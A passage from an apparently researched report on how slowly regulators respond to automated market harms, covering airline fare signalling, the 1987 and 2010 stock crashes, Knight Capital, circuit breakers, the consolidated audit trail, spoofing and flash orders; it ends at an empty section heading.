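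The airline case offers little evidence about programs that might learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. It was probably also easier to prove than a case against such a program would be, because employees at Delta and Continental wrote down what the fare filings meant and investigators found their notes. A program that had learned to match its rivals' prices might not leave such records.

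### What it cost passengers

The government gave several conflicting estimates of the harm. The Deseret News article reports both that the airlines used the system to raise fares by as much as $1.9 billion and that the department had accused them of raising fares by up to half a billion dollars between 1988 and 1992. Klein, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, told Congress in *The State of Competition in the Airline Industry* that the signalling had cost consumers up to $2 billion. Baker wrote that the losses were "potentially" in the billions.

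All of these are upper limits, and none comes with a published calculation. The only figure with a clear scope is much smaller. Baker, as an economic expert for the government, estimated that one agreement had cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. If the other 371 routes had been similar, that agreement would have cost about $150 million in total, and a few dozen like it would have cost billions. But the 29 may have been the busiest routes, and other agreements may have been smaller or shorter.

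Baker also discusses an independent estimate from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, that price leadership cost passengers $356 million a year in the 1980s. In price leadership, one airline raises fares and others follow. Baker thought the estimate probably missed much of the harm in this case because the researchers looked for airlines whose average fares followed a rival's from one quarter to the next. Most of the alleged negotiations began and ended within a single quarter.

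Domestic airlines sold about $40 billion of tickets a year. At that rate, a loss to passengers of $500 million to $2 billion would be roughly 0.3% to 1% of sales between April 1988 and December 1992, or about 50 cents to $2 on a $200 ticket. The harm was uneven, as the $138 increase between Dallas and Chicago shows, but most passengers would not have known they had lost anything, which makes this an especially clear case of gradual harm. A traveller who did suspect something could not have seen the footnote codes.

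### What the judgments banned, and what they allowed

The judgments ran for ten years. They prohibited first ticket dates, so every fare in the database had to be one that a customer could buy. They allowed last ticket dates only for sales that an airline had advertised to the public and, under the 1994 judgment, for fares that matched another airline's sale. Airlines could no longer use duplicate or empty footnotes to link fares, put a rival's initials in a fare code, or file a fare intended solely to communicate their plans. ATPCO could not send fare changes to the airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems.

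The department also tried to anticipate how airlines might get around the ban. In 1992 it warned that they might use travel dates, which limit when a passenger can fly, instead of ticket dates, and it explained that the settlement covered this too.

American refused to sign the judgment until it knew exactly what it could still do. In January 1994 its lawyer sent the department a list of pricing practices, and the department confirmed that the judgment permitted all of them. In one example, airline A raises its fares by 10% on a Friday. On Saturday airline B raises its own by only 5%. On Sunday A withdraws its increase, and B then does the same. The next Friday A raises its fares by 5%, and on Saturday B matches it. The lawyer also asked whether this could become a regular pattern, and the department did not object to that either.

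That looks a lot like a proposal, a counterproposal and an agreement, except that customers could buy these fares, so A risked losing sales to B for at least a day each time. The department considered that risk enough to make the fares genuine. The cost was real, but over a weekend it was probably modest, and an airline could afford it fairly often.

The letter also covered retaliation. In its example, Airline A offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to Airline B. B matches it and offers $101 on a route that matters to A. B withdraws both fares after a day, and A withdraws its own a day later. The department replied that it had no present intention to challenge this conduct under the judgment or antitrust law. The example is very similar to what American did to Delta in 1989, except that it doesn't use footnote codes.

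Baker's argument explains why the department allowed so much to continue. It could ask a court to ban a code that was useless to customers, but it could hardly ask one to stop airlines from cutting a fare on Friday and raising it on Sunday. The judgments made bargaining between airlines slower and riskier, but that may not have been enough to bring fares down.

### Fares after the settlement

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared changes in fares and ticket sales in the parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with changes in the parts it was less likely to affect. A change that affected every route equally, such as a rise in fuel prices, should cancel out in this comparison.

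Miller found that fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. If growing demand had pushed fares up, airlines should have sold more tickets. Airlines that face each other on many routes have more places to retaliate, which tends to support higher fares. Miller found that the influence of this multimarket contact weakened for a time and then recovered. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

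Airlines under investigation may have become more careful everywhere, including on the less affected routes used for comparison, in which case Miller would have underestimated the initial fall in fares. The later rise is harder to dismiss as a flaw in the comparison. The simplest explanation is that the airlines avoided coordinating while the government was watching closely, then learned to coordinate within the rules they had agreed to, using the limits described in the letter of January 1994.

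Fares fell before any order was in force and rose once the orders were in place, so the harm did not end when the binding response came.

### American's penalty in 2004

Four days before the judgment against American was due to expire on 10 August 2004, the Department of Justice asked the court to hold the airline in contempt. In its *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause*, the department alleged that American had used travel dates to send signals, a practice the department had warned about twelve years earlier.

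American had filed fares that required passengers to book four days further ahead than before, but only for travel after a future date unrelated to any season, special event or new service. Because the stricter rule did not yet apply to current travel, American lost few passengers while it waited to see what its rivals would do. When they did not follow, it filed low fares in their hub markets. Some of these had the same travel dates as its own stricter fares, and the dates served the purpose that footnote codes had served earlier.

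The department also accused American of filing cheaper fares without cancelling more expensive ones that had the same rules and the same seats available. No sensible customer would choose the more expensive fare, so it could only interest other airlines.

American agreed to settle, again without admitting anything. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004), which the court entered on 23 September, required American to pay $3 million. For seven years, it also barred the airline from using travel dates to raise fares or to retaliate on a rival's routes, with exceptions for seasons, holidays and special events. The penalty was small compared with the government's estimates of the original harm, though the petition described American's use of the stricter booking rule as a single occasion.

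### The JetBlue and Spirit trial

The last of these orders expired in 2011. In 2023 the department raised the issue again when it sued to stop JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-cost airline, for $3.8 billion. It argued that Spirit often refused to match other airlines' fare increases, and that without Spirit the rest could coordinate more easily.

In its complaint, the Department of Justice (2023) described a practice known in the industry as "flashing". In February 2020 JetBlue noticed that Southwest was selling a cheaper advance-purchase fare between Boston and Baltimore. JetBlue filed a fare in the ATPCO database and quickly cancelled it, and the department said it did so to alert Southwest to the difference. An airline can use a flash much as it could use a first ticket date, to signal rivals with little risk of having to sell anything at the fare it files.

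The evidence at trial was mixed. *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion*, a Bloomberg report republished by Air Freight News, covers the testimony. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, said airlines sometimes cut fares to signal a rival to "back off and raise prices". A JetBlue pricing manager, Evan Jarashow, had received an email in which his staff planned to "flash American" over its lower fares between Boston and Philadelphia. He denied that his team was trying to signal about prices, but he had testified in an earlier case that pointing out a fare difference "could be a reason" to file a fare and then cancel it.

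In a brief before the trial, the Department of Justice (2023) claimed that JetBlue and other airlines had continued much of the coordination that the old judgments "were designed to prevent", such as using low fares on one route to discourage a rival's low fares on another. In March 2019, for instance, American filed a low fare between Boston and Los Angeles. JetBlue answered with low fares on several profitable routes that American also flew, and both airlines withdrew their discounts.

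This is hard to reconcile with the department's 1994 letter, in which it declined to object to almost the same sequence of moves, with $101 fares. The department may have come to regret that answer. The court blocked the merger in January 2024, but the suit was about whether JetBlue could buy Spirit, so the judge did not have to decide whether these signals were themselves illegal.

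## Stock-market crashes and automated trading, from 1987 to the present

Regulators moved faster after stock-market crashes than they did in either of the airline cases. After the crashes of October 1987 and May 2010, US officials began investigating within days or hours, and new limits on trading took effect within a year. Regulators took far longer to build a record of who was trading, although investigators had asked for one in 1988.

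### How portfolio insurance sold into a falling market

From the early 1980s, financial advisers offered pension funds "portfolio insurance", a way to limit their losses on shares. Funds followed a computer formula, selling shares as prices fell and buying them as prices rose, rather than claiming their losses from an insurer.

In a simple version, the fund chooses a floor, the lowest value it can accept, and keeps this amount in shares:

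3 × (value of the fund − floor)

Suppose the fund is worth $100 million and its floor is $80 million. It holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The formula now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million. After a second fall of 10%, it sells another $8.4 million. The fund stays above its floor unless prices drop by more than a third before it can sell.

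The formulas that funds used in 1987 involved harder mathematics but led to similar trades. One fund's $12 million sale would hardly have moved the market, but by then portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of investments. If funds worth $60 billion had all followed the formula above, a 10% fall would have made them sell $7.2 billion of shares. Sales on that scale push prices down further, which triggers more sales under the formula, whereas a human seller might have stopped to consider whether shares had become cheap.

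The funds mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks. When their selling pushed the price of the futures below the value of the shares, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares to profit from the gap. This trade, known as index arbitrage, spread the selling from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

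### The crash of October 1987 and the Brady report

Share prices fell sharply in the middle of October 1987. By the close on Friday 16 October, the formulas had called for about $12 billion of sales over three days, and the funds had made only about $4 billion. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%, a record for one day. The next day nearly brought the markets to a halt. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which recounts this history, there were so many more sellers than buyers by midday on Tuesday that trading stopped in numerous stocks. Several options and futures exchanges also suspended trading, without coordinating with each other. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US stock markets. The CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading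 Commission, regulates futures.)

President Reagan announced an investigation on 23 October, four days after the crash, and chose Nicholas Brady, an investment banker and former senator, to lead it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission* describes 44 staff members crammed into two rooms of the Federal Reserve Bank in New York, working 20-hour days to piece together millions of trades. On 8 January they delivered the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady report.

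Brady's team blamed bad trade figures, rising interest rates and a proposed tax on takeovers for starting the fall. But it concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse "both directly and indirectly", in the words of a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1988). The direct effect came from the funds' own sales, and the indirect effect from other traders, who knew that the funds still had billions left to sell and hurried to sell first.

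The report recommended that all markets jointly apply circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit. It also recommended a system to record each trade, its time and the customer behind it across the related markets, because the investigators had struggled to find out who had bought and sold.

A committee of inquiry appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the index futures traded, disputed this account. On 19 and 20 October, futures had appeared to trade far below the value of the shares, which made it look as if futures were dragging the stock market down. In its *Final Report* (1988), the committee argued that part of this gap was an illusion caused by delays in trading and reporting. If a share had not traded for an hour, the stock index still used its old, higher price. The exchange made its money from futures, so it had a reason to prefer this explanation.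 The point about old prices is sound, but it doesn't change how much the funds sold.

A broader objection is that shares also fell heavily that month in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. In New York, the large portfolio insurers sold about $2 billion of the roughly $21 billion of shares traded on 19 October, although they accounted for a much larger proportion of futures sales. Culp, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposed the remedies, arguing that measures meant to stabilize the markets would backfire.

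By September 1988 there were enough conflicting studies of the October 1987 crash for an SEC commissioner to circulate a reading list. The evidence suggests that portfolio insurance deepened and sped up a fall that would have happened anyway, but nobody has established by how much.

Counting from the early 1980s, regulators took about six years to notice the harms of portfolio insurance and one more year to act. The SEC approved the first circuit breakers on 19 October 1988, the anniversary of the crash. No rule banned portfolio insurance itself, but many funds gave it up after finding that they could not sell fast enough when they most needed to.

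### Circuit breakers that went out of date

The 1988 rules halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (roughly 12% at the time) below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (roughly 20%). The officials who designed the rules expected to review the point thresholds every quarter to keep the percentages about the same.

The limits were still 250 and 400 points at the start of 1997, by which time the Dow had more than tripled and a 250-point fall was less than 4%. Regulators then let the limits rise to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October 1997 the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow took only 24 minutes to reach the 550-point limit, which closed the markets for the day. Some traders may have rushed to sell before the second halt.

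The Dow had fallen only 7%, and nearly everyone agreed afterwards that this did not justify closing the market early. In April 1998 the SEC and CFTC therefore approved trading halts for falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, but a fall that reached 10% at or after 2:30 p.m. would not trigger the first halt. These rules still applied in May 2010.

### How programs took over trading, 1998 to 2009

By then, two SEC rules had changed the market. Regulation ATS, adopted in 1998, let electronic trading systems compete with the stock exchanges without becoming full exchanges. Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, generally barred an exchange from completing a trade at a worse price than another exchange displayed. Most of it took effect in 2007. But the rule protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately. An exchange whose staff took several seconds to answer could lose the order, so the New York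 Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated most of its trading.

Both rules aimed to get investors better prices through competition, and in many ways they succeeded. They also spread trading across many venues. The NYSE's share of the volume in its listed stocks fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009.

High-frequency traders did well in this market. Their programs buy and sell within seconds or less, keep small holdings and usually end the day owning almost nothing. These traders profit from tiny price differences many thousands of times a day, and they rely on being faster than others. By 2009, estimates typically put their share of US stock trading at half or more.

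High-frequency trading programs had largely replaced the exchanges' official market makers, dealers who had to offer to buy and sell throughout the day. Investors could trade more cheaply with the programs on a normal day, but most high-frequency firms had no duty to keep buying when prices fell. In January 2010 the SEC invited comments on whether such trading created risks for the market as a whole, but it had not yet documented any harm.

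### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, gives the fullest official account of the flash crash. Investors began the day worried that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

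At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used people as well as several programs, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

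**2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders had bought many of the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300. They now sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. As in 1987, arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The fund's program then made matters worse because it set its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, as if heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would sell 9,000, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

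In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. SEC and CFTC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter new orders during the pause, but no trades took place. More buyers came forward, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

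Conditions in many individual stocks, however, then got worse. The sudden fall had triggered safety limits in trading firms' own programs, which stopped so that staff could check what was happening. Some people suspected faulty data. Others feared that exchanges would later cancel one side of their trades and leave them exposed, or that there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to buy fewer shares, and a significant number left the market altogether.

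Market makers who had to quote prices at all times could use a "stub quote", an offer so far from the market price that they never expected anyone to take it, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. An investor who chose $36 for a $40 share would have expected to get about that much, but with the real buyers gone, the order could go through at one cent.

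Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to times published by CME Group, the futures exchange's parent company. The futures had begun recovering more than two minutes earlier. The NYSE had slowed trading in Accenture to give buyers time to arrive, but orders went to other exchanges that had not slowed trading. In their preliminary report, CFTC and SEC staff recorded disagreement over whether the NYSE's slowdowns had helped or done harm.

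By about 3:00 most prices had recovered. Over 98% of the shares traded after 2:40 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges cancelled them. They let trades with smaller differences stand, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss.

### Why trading didn't stop

At its lowest point the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger the circuit breakers. Before 2:30, a 10% fall would have halted trading, but the crash began after that, when only a 20% fall would have done so. The 1998 revision, made after the early closure of 1997, had removed the halt for smaller falls in the last 90 minutes of the day.

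By 2010, the 1988 rule would have stopped trading too often. It applied when the Dow fell 250 points, which by then was only a 2.3% drop. The rule would have halted trading shortly before that year's crash, but also on many days when nothing was wrong.

The futures exchange had also dropped a limit in January 2008, to match another exchange's rules. The limit, introduced after 1987, had barred trading in index futures at prices more than 5% below the previous day's level, usually for ten minutes at a time. The E-mini was already down more than 4% before the sharpest part of the fall, so the old limit might have stopped the decline a few minutes earlier. But it would not have brought back the buyers of individual stocks. Neither would a halt based on the Dow, because an index can look fairly normal while some of the stocks outside it trade at a cent.

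### What the trading records showed

The joint report put the fund's sale at the start of a chain of events, but the sale does not fully explain what followed. It made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, as the price collapsed, and the other 40,000 in the six minutes afterwards, as the price rose. The number of buyers mattered as much as the size of the sale.

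Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the buyers and sellers directly, using the futures exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The records identified more than 15,000 accounts. They first looked for accounts that traded all day while holding very little. Among other tests, an account's end-of-day holding had to average no more than 5% of the amount it had traded. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

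In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts made up 34% of all trading. But they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On the day of the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Arbitrage traders and similar traders bought most of the difference.

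The researchers also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with price changes. Market makers tended to buy while the price was falling, which cushions a fall. High-frequency traders tended to buy while it was rising and sell while it was falling, perhaps because they spotted price changes first and traded before slower rivals could update their offers. During the crash, only the market makers' pattern changed. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while market makers held theirs until after it.

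So the programs were working as they did every day, but there were too few other buyers. This makes regulation difficult, because a firm could pass any test of whether its program works as intended and still make a crash worse. However, the study covers only completed trades, not cancelled orders, and it shows that holdings and prices moved together without establishing which caused which.

Such a study was possible because all E-mini contracts traded on one exchange, which sent the CFTC a record of every trade by the next day. The SEC had no comparable record of stock trades.

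### The first fixes and Knight Capital

The SEC and CFTC announced a review on the day of the crash (SEC 2010), so they recognized the problem within hours of the event. Measured from deployment, recognition took about three years if the count starts in 2007, when most of Regulation NMS took effect, or about twelve if it starts with the 1998 rule. The first binding response came five weeks after the crash.

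| Measure | When it took effect | Time since 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Halts in single stocks | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market Access Rule | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Limit up-limit down bands | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Regulation SCI | November 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| MiFID II (EU) | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Audit trail: brokers begin reporting | June 2020 | 10 years 1 month |
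| Regulation AT | Never: proposed in November 2015, withdrawn in June 2020 | |

The single-stock halts began as a six-month trial. Trading in an S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price rose or fell 10% within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* explains. The exchanges could move this fast because the rule was simple, they already had the prices it depended on, and nobody needed to know who had caused the crash. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes that November.

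The Market Access Rule required brokers to check every order, including their own, before it reached an exchange, and to block any that were plainly mistaken or exceeded a financial limit. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, so the crash may have sped up its adoption but did not prompt it.

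An error at Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, tested both measures on 1 August 2012. A technician installing new software on Knight's eight order-routing computers had missed one. That morning, a signal meant for the new software switched on old code on that computer, which failed to detect that customers' orders had already been filled and kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and lost over $460 million.

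The price halts did little to help because a firm can ruin itself without moving prices enough to trigger them. Most of the 154 stocks did not move 10% within five minutes, so trading in them continued while Knight ran up billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

The Market Access Rule had been in force for more than a year, and the controls it required should have caught the error. Knight had controls, but they did not compare the orders leaving its computers with those that customers had placed, and nothing automatically stopped its trading when losses mounted. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but nobody acted on them. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

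Knight survived only because other firms invested $400 million. It bore most of the loss itself, so the incident was less of an externality than the flash crash, but it showed that the effectiveness of a rule requiring controls depends on how well each firm builds them.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

The single-stock halts reacted to bad trades instead of preventing them, so one mistake could halt trading in a stock for no good reason. Erroneous trades in Washington Post shares set off the first halt on 16 June 2010.

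In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing the halts with limit up-limit down bands. A stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of that average. If the average is $40, no exchange may complete a trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In the same month, the market declines that trigger market-wide halts were lowered to 7%, 13% and 20%, now measured by the S&P 500. Only the 20% halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

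The next serious test came on 24 August 2015, after a plunge in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 opened about 5% lower, and the Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes. The bands achieved their designers' main aim, as no large company's shares traded at a cent. But they also set off almost 1,300 trading pauses in more than 450 stocks and funds, and caused a problem not seen in 2010.

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and people trade the fund itself like a share. If a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. But when trading in some of those shares has paused or not yet started, traders can't be sure what they are worth or sell them to offset the risk of buying the fund, so they may wait. That morning some funds fell by a third or more, although the shares they held fell far less. Pauses in trading of the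 funds themselves also kept out buyers who could have closed the gap.

The bands had therefore worked for individual companies but disrupted the links between a fund and its shares. The exchanges later changed how stocks reopen after a pause. No market-wide halt occurred that day because the S&P 500 did not fall 7%. Market-wide halts did occur on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

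Regulation SCI took effect ten weeks after the August crash. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious faults to the SEC. The SEC had proposed it in 2013, with Knight's failure in mind, but the rule did not cover ordinary brokers like Knight.

### Futures and Europe

The flash crash began in a futures market, but US futures regulation changed the least. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some algorithmic trading firms to register with it, test their programs and keep their source code ready for inspection. The firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that officials should need a subpoena to see it. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it instead adopted three general principles requiring exchanges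 to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

The CFTC's restraint is easier to defend for exchanges than for trading firms. The five-second pause in Chicago was probably the most effective safeguard of 6 May 2010, and the exchange had built it without being required to. But an exchange cannot test the firms' programs from outside.

In January 2018, the EU's trading law, MiFID II, brought in stricter rules than the US had, but seven years later than the first American halts. Firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, test their programs and be able to cancel all their orders at once. High-frequency traders must also keep accurate records of every order, including those they cancel.

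### The record of who traded

The most basic problem in 2010 was that nobody could quickly see what had happened. Twelve days after the crash, CFTC and SEC staff wrote that trading took place in microseconds, but that the collection of data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated". They had to gather and check records in different formats from many firms and exchanges. The final report came out almost five months after a crash that had lasted about half an hour. It still missed things, and US prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini that day until 2015.

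In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order and trade in US stocks and options. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. Brokers began to report in June 2020, 32 years after the Brady report had recommended keeping records of customers and the times of their trades. *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* (Accounting Today, 2025) reports that the system had cost more than $500 million to build by 2025 and that its original budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

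The delay came partly from the size of the task and partly from disputes over who should pay and what the government should be allowed to know. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down how the SEC had divided the costs, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. Critics also objected on privacy grounds, since the record could reveal the trading of millions of people who were not under suspicion. The SEC has since stopped collecting personal details for it. That protects investors, but the audit trail no longer directly names the customer, which was one of the things Brady's investigators had wanted to know.

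Its clocks are also imprecise. The SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 slow, their timestamps for the same moment will differ by a tenth of a second. High-frequency programs can react many times in that interval, so investigators could still be unsure which of two brokers acted first.

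The system is now due for another overhaul. In August 2026, SEC Chair Atkins wrote to the exchanges that he wanted the agency to take responsibility for it (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). On 20 November, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613 (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The audit trail would continue under the proposal, but the SEC would take it over from 29 exchanges and associations, Congress would fund it, and firms would report much the same data as they do now (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

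Funding the audit trail from the federal budget would settle the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but a future Congress could then underfund it without repealing anything. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027, more than seventeen years after the flash crash.

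## Trading harms that came without a crash

Investigators need trading records most when there has been no crash, because the records may be the only sign that anyone lost money. In the years around 2010, some traders used programs to mislead others by placing orders they meant to cancel. Some exchanges privately showed customers' orders to fast traders first. Trading firms spent heavily to beat each other by millionths of a second, and other investors bore part of the cost. Congress banned placing orders with the intent to cancel them in 2010, but the rule that lets exchanges show orders to fast traders first is still in force, and firms still compete on speed.

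### Spoofing

People can spoof a market by hand, but a program can do it thousands of times, taking a little from each victim. At the trial of Michael Coscia, a New Jersey trader, one victim testified that his firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Another put his firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

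Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, eleven weeks after the flash crash. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the crash prompted the ban. The Seventh Circuit found almost no legislative history for it beyond a senator's remark that the CFTC had asked for power over disruptive trading. The total lag is hard to calculate because spoofing is older than computers and nobody recorded when a program was first used for it.

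The delay between the ban and its enforcement is easier to measure. Coscia's programs ran from August to October 2011. The CFTC (2013) brought its first civil case under the ban against him and his firm in July 2013, and they paid $2.8 million in penalties and surrendered profits. On 3 November 2015, more than five years after Congress passed the ban, a jury took about an hour to convict him in the first federal prosecution for spoofing (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market*). The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

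Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so the offence depends on intent. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains that a spoofer must intend to cancel the order before anyone accepts it, and that recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors had unusually good evidence of Coscia's intent. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On one exchange, about 52% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.5% of his large ones. Coscia argued on appeal that the ban was too vague to enforce, and lost in August 2017.

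Navinder Sarao, the London trader, allegedly kept spoofing for almost five years after the flash crash. The CFTC (2015) said that he adapted ordinary trading software in June 2009 to place several very large sell orders at once and keep them just out of reach of buyers. He allegedly used it on more than 400 trading days from April 2010 to April 2015, including for more than two hours before the crash. US authorities unsealed the charges on 21 April 2015, and DW's *'Flash Crash' trader fights extradition* (2015) reports that an anonymous tip had led them to him. The CFTC received records of completed trades every day, but these would have shown little of the spoofing because most of his large orders never resulted in trades.

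Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to hand over $12.9 million in illegal profits (Fortune, 2016). Prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash, which may be true, but the program cannot have been enough to cause a crash on its own. By the government's account, he used it on hundreds of days when the market did not crash. He received a year of home detention in January 2020, after helping the government find other market cheats (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

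Cases still take years. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) describes a May 2026 settlement over about 50 alleged instances of spoofing, the last in September 2019. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) says spoofing remains one of the CFTC's enforcement priorities.

### Flash orders

US exchanges must publish their best prices. A 1978 rule exempted any bid or offer that somebody accepted or withdrew at once, because recording every fleeting offer on a crowded trading floor was impractical. The SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2009) explains how electronic exchanges later used the exemption for another purpose.

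Suppose the lowest public offer for a share is $20.15, on exchange B. An investor's order to buy at that price arrives at exchange A, which has no seller. Exchange A shows the order to its own participants for up to half a second instead of passing it straight to B, and a fast program sells to the investor at $20.15. The investor pays the same price, but the seller on B, who had offered that price publicly, loses the trade. If this happened often, fewer people would post their best prices, and investors would find it harder to tell what a share was worth. The investor also takes a risk, because if no program responds, the offer on B may be gone by the time the order gets there.

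The SEC had itself approved electronic flash orders, for options in January 2004 and for stocks in September 2006. Its request for comments on the stock proposal drew none. Opposition grew only after Nasdaq and BATS, two large competitors, decided to offer flash orders in the spring of 2009. That July, Senator Charles Schumer of New York complained formally to the SEC (SEC Historical Society's *Reevaluating the National Market System*). Computerwoche reported that he also threatened to introduce a bill if the agency did not act.

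On 17 September 2009 the SEC proposed to remove the exemption. Its chairman said that flash orders gave some traders "a momentary head-start" (Schapiro 2009, *Statement Before the Commission Open Meeting*). The recognition lag was therefore three years for stocks and more than five and a half for options. Flash orders still made up only 3.1% of stock trading and 1.9% of options trading in July 2009, so the SEC was acting partly on what might happen if every exchange adopted them.

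The proposal then stalled. Nasdaq and BATS had already stopped offering flash orders on 1 September, and a third venue, Direct Edge, stopped on 28 February 2011, according to Themis Trading's *Flash Dead. Don’t Let The Door Hit You in the…* (2011). Flash orders remained in options, where the case for them was stronger. An exchange charges a fee to a trader who accepts an offer posted there, and a flash can avoid that fee by finding a seller without sending the order to an exchange that charges it. A commenter cited in a later SEC notice, *Elimination of Flash Order Exception from Rule 602 of Regulation NMS*, put the fee for small investors at 0.266% of the average option price, about fifteen times the equivalent for stocks. Others feared that a ban would raise the fees further.

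An SEC official told an options conference that the agency had a lot to do and could not say when it would return to the subject (Institutional Investor). It apparently never did, and the exemption was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026.

Flash orders had therefore still drawn no binding response almost seventeen years after the SEC put the problem on record. In the stock market, however, public criticism and the threat of a ban had persuaded three of the main venues to drop them within eighteen months. Here, the time without a binding response greatly overstates how long the harm lasted.

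### Picking off a stale price

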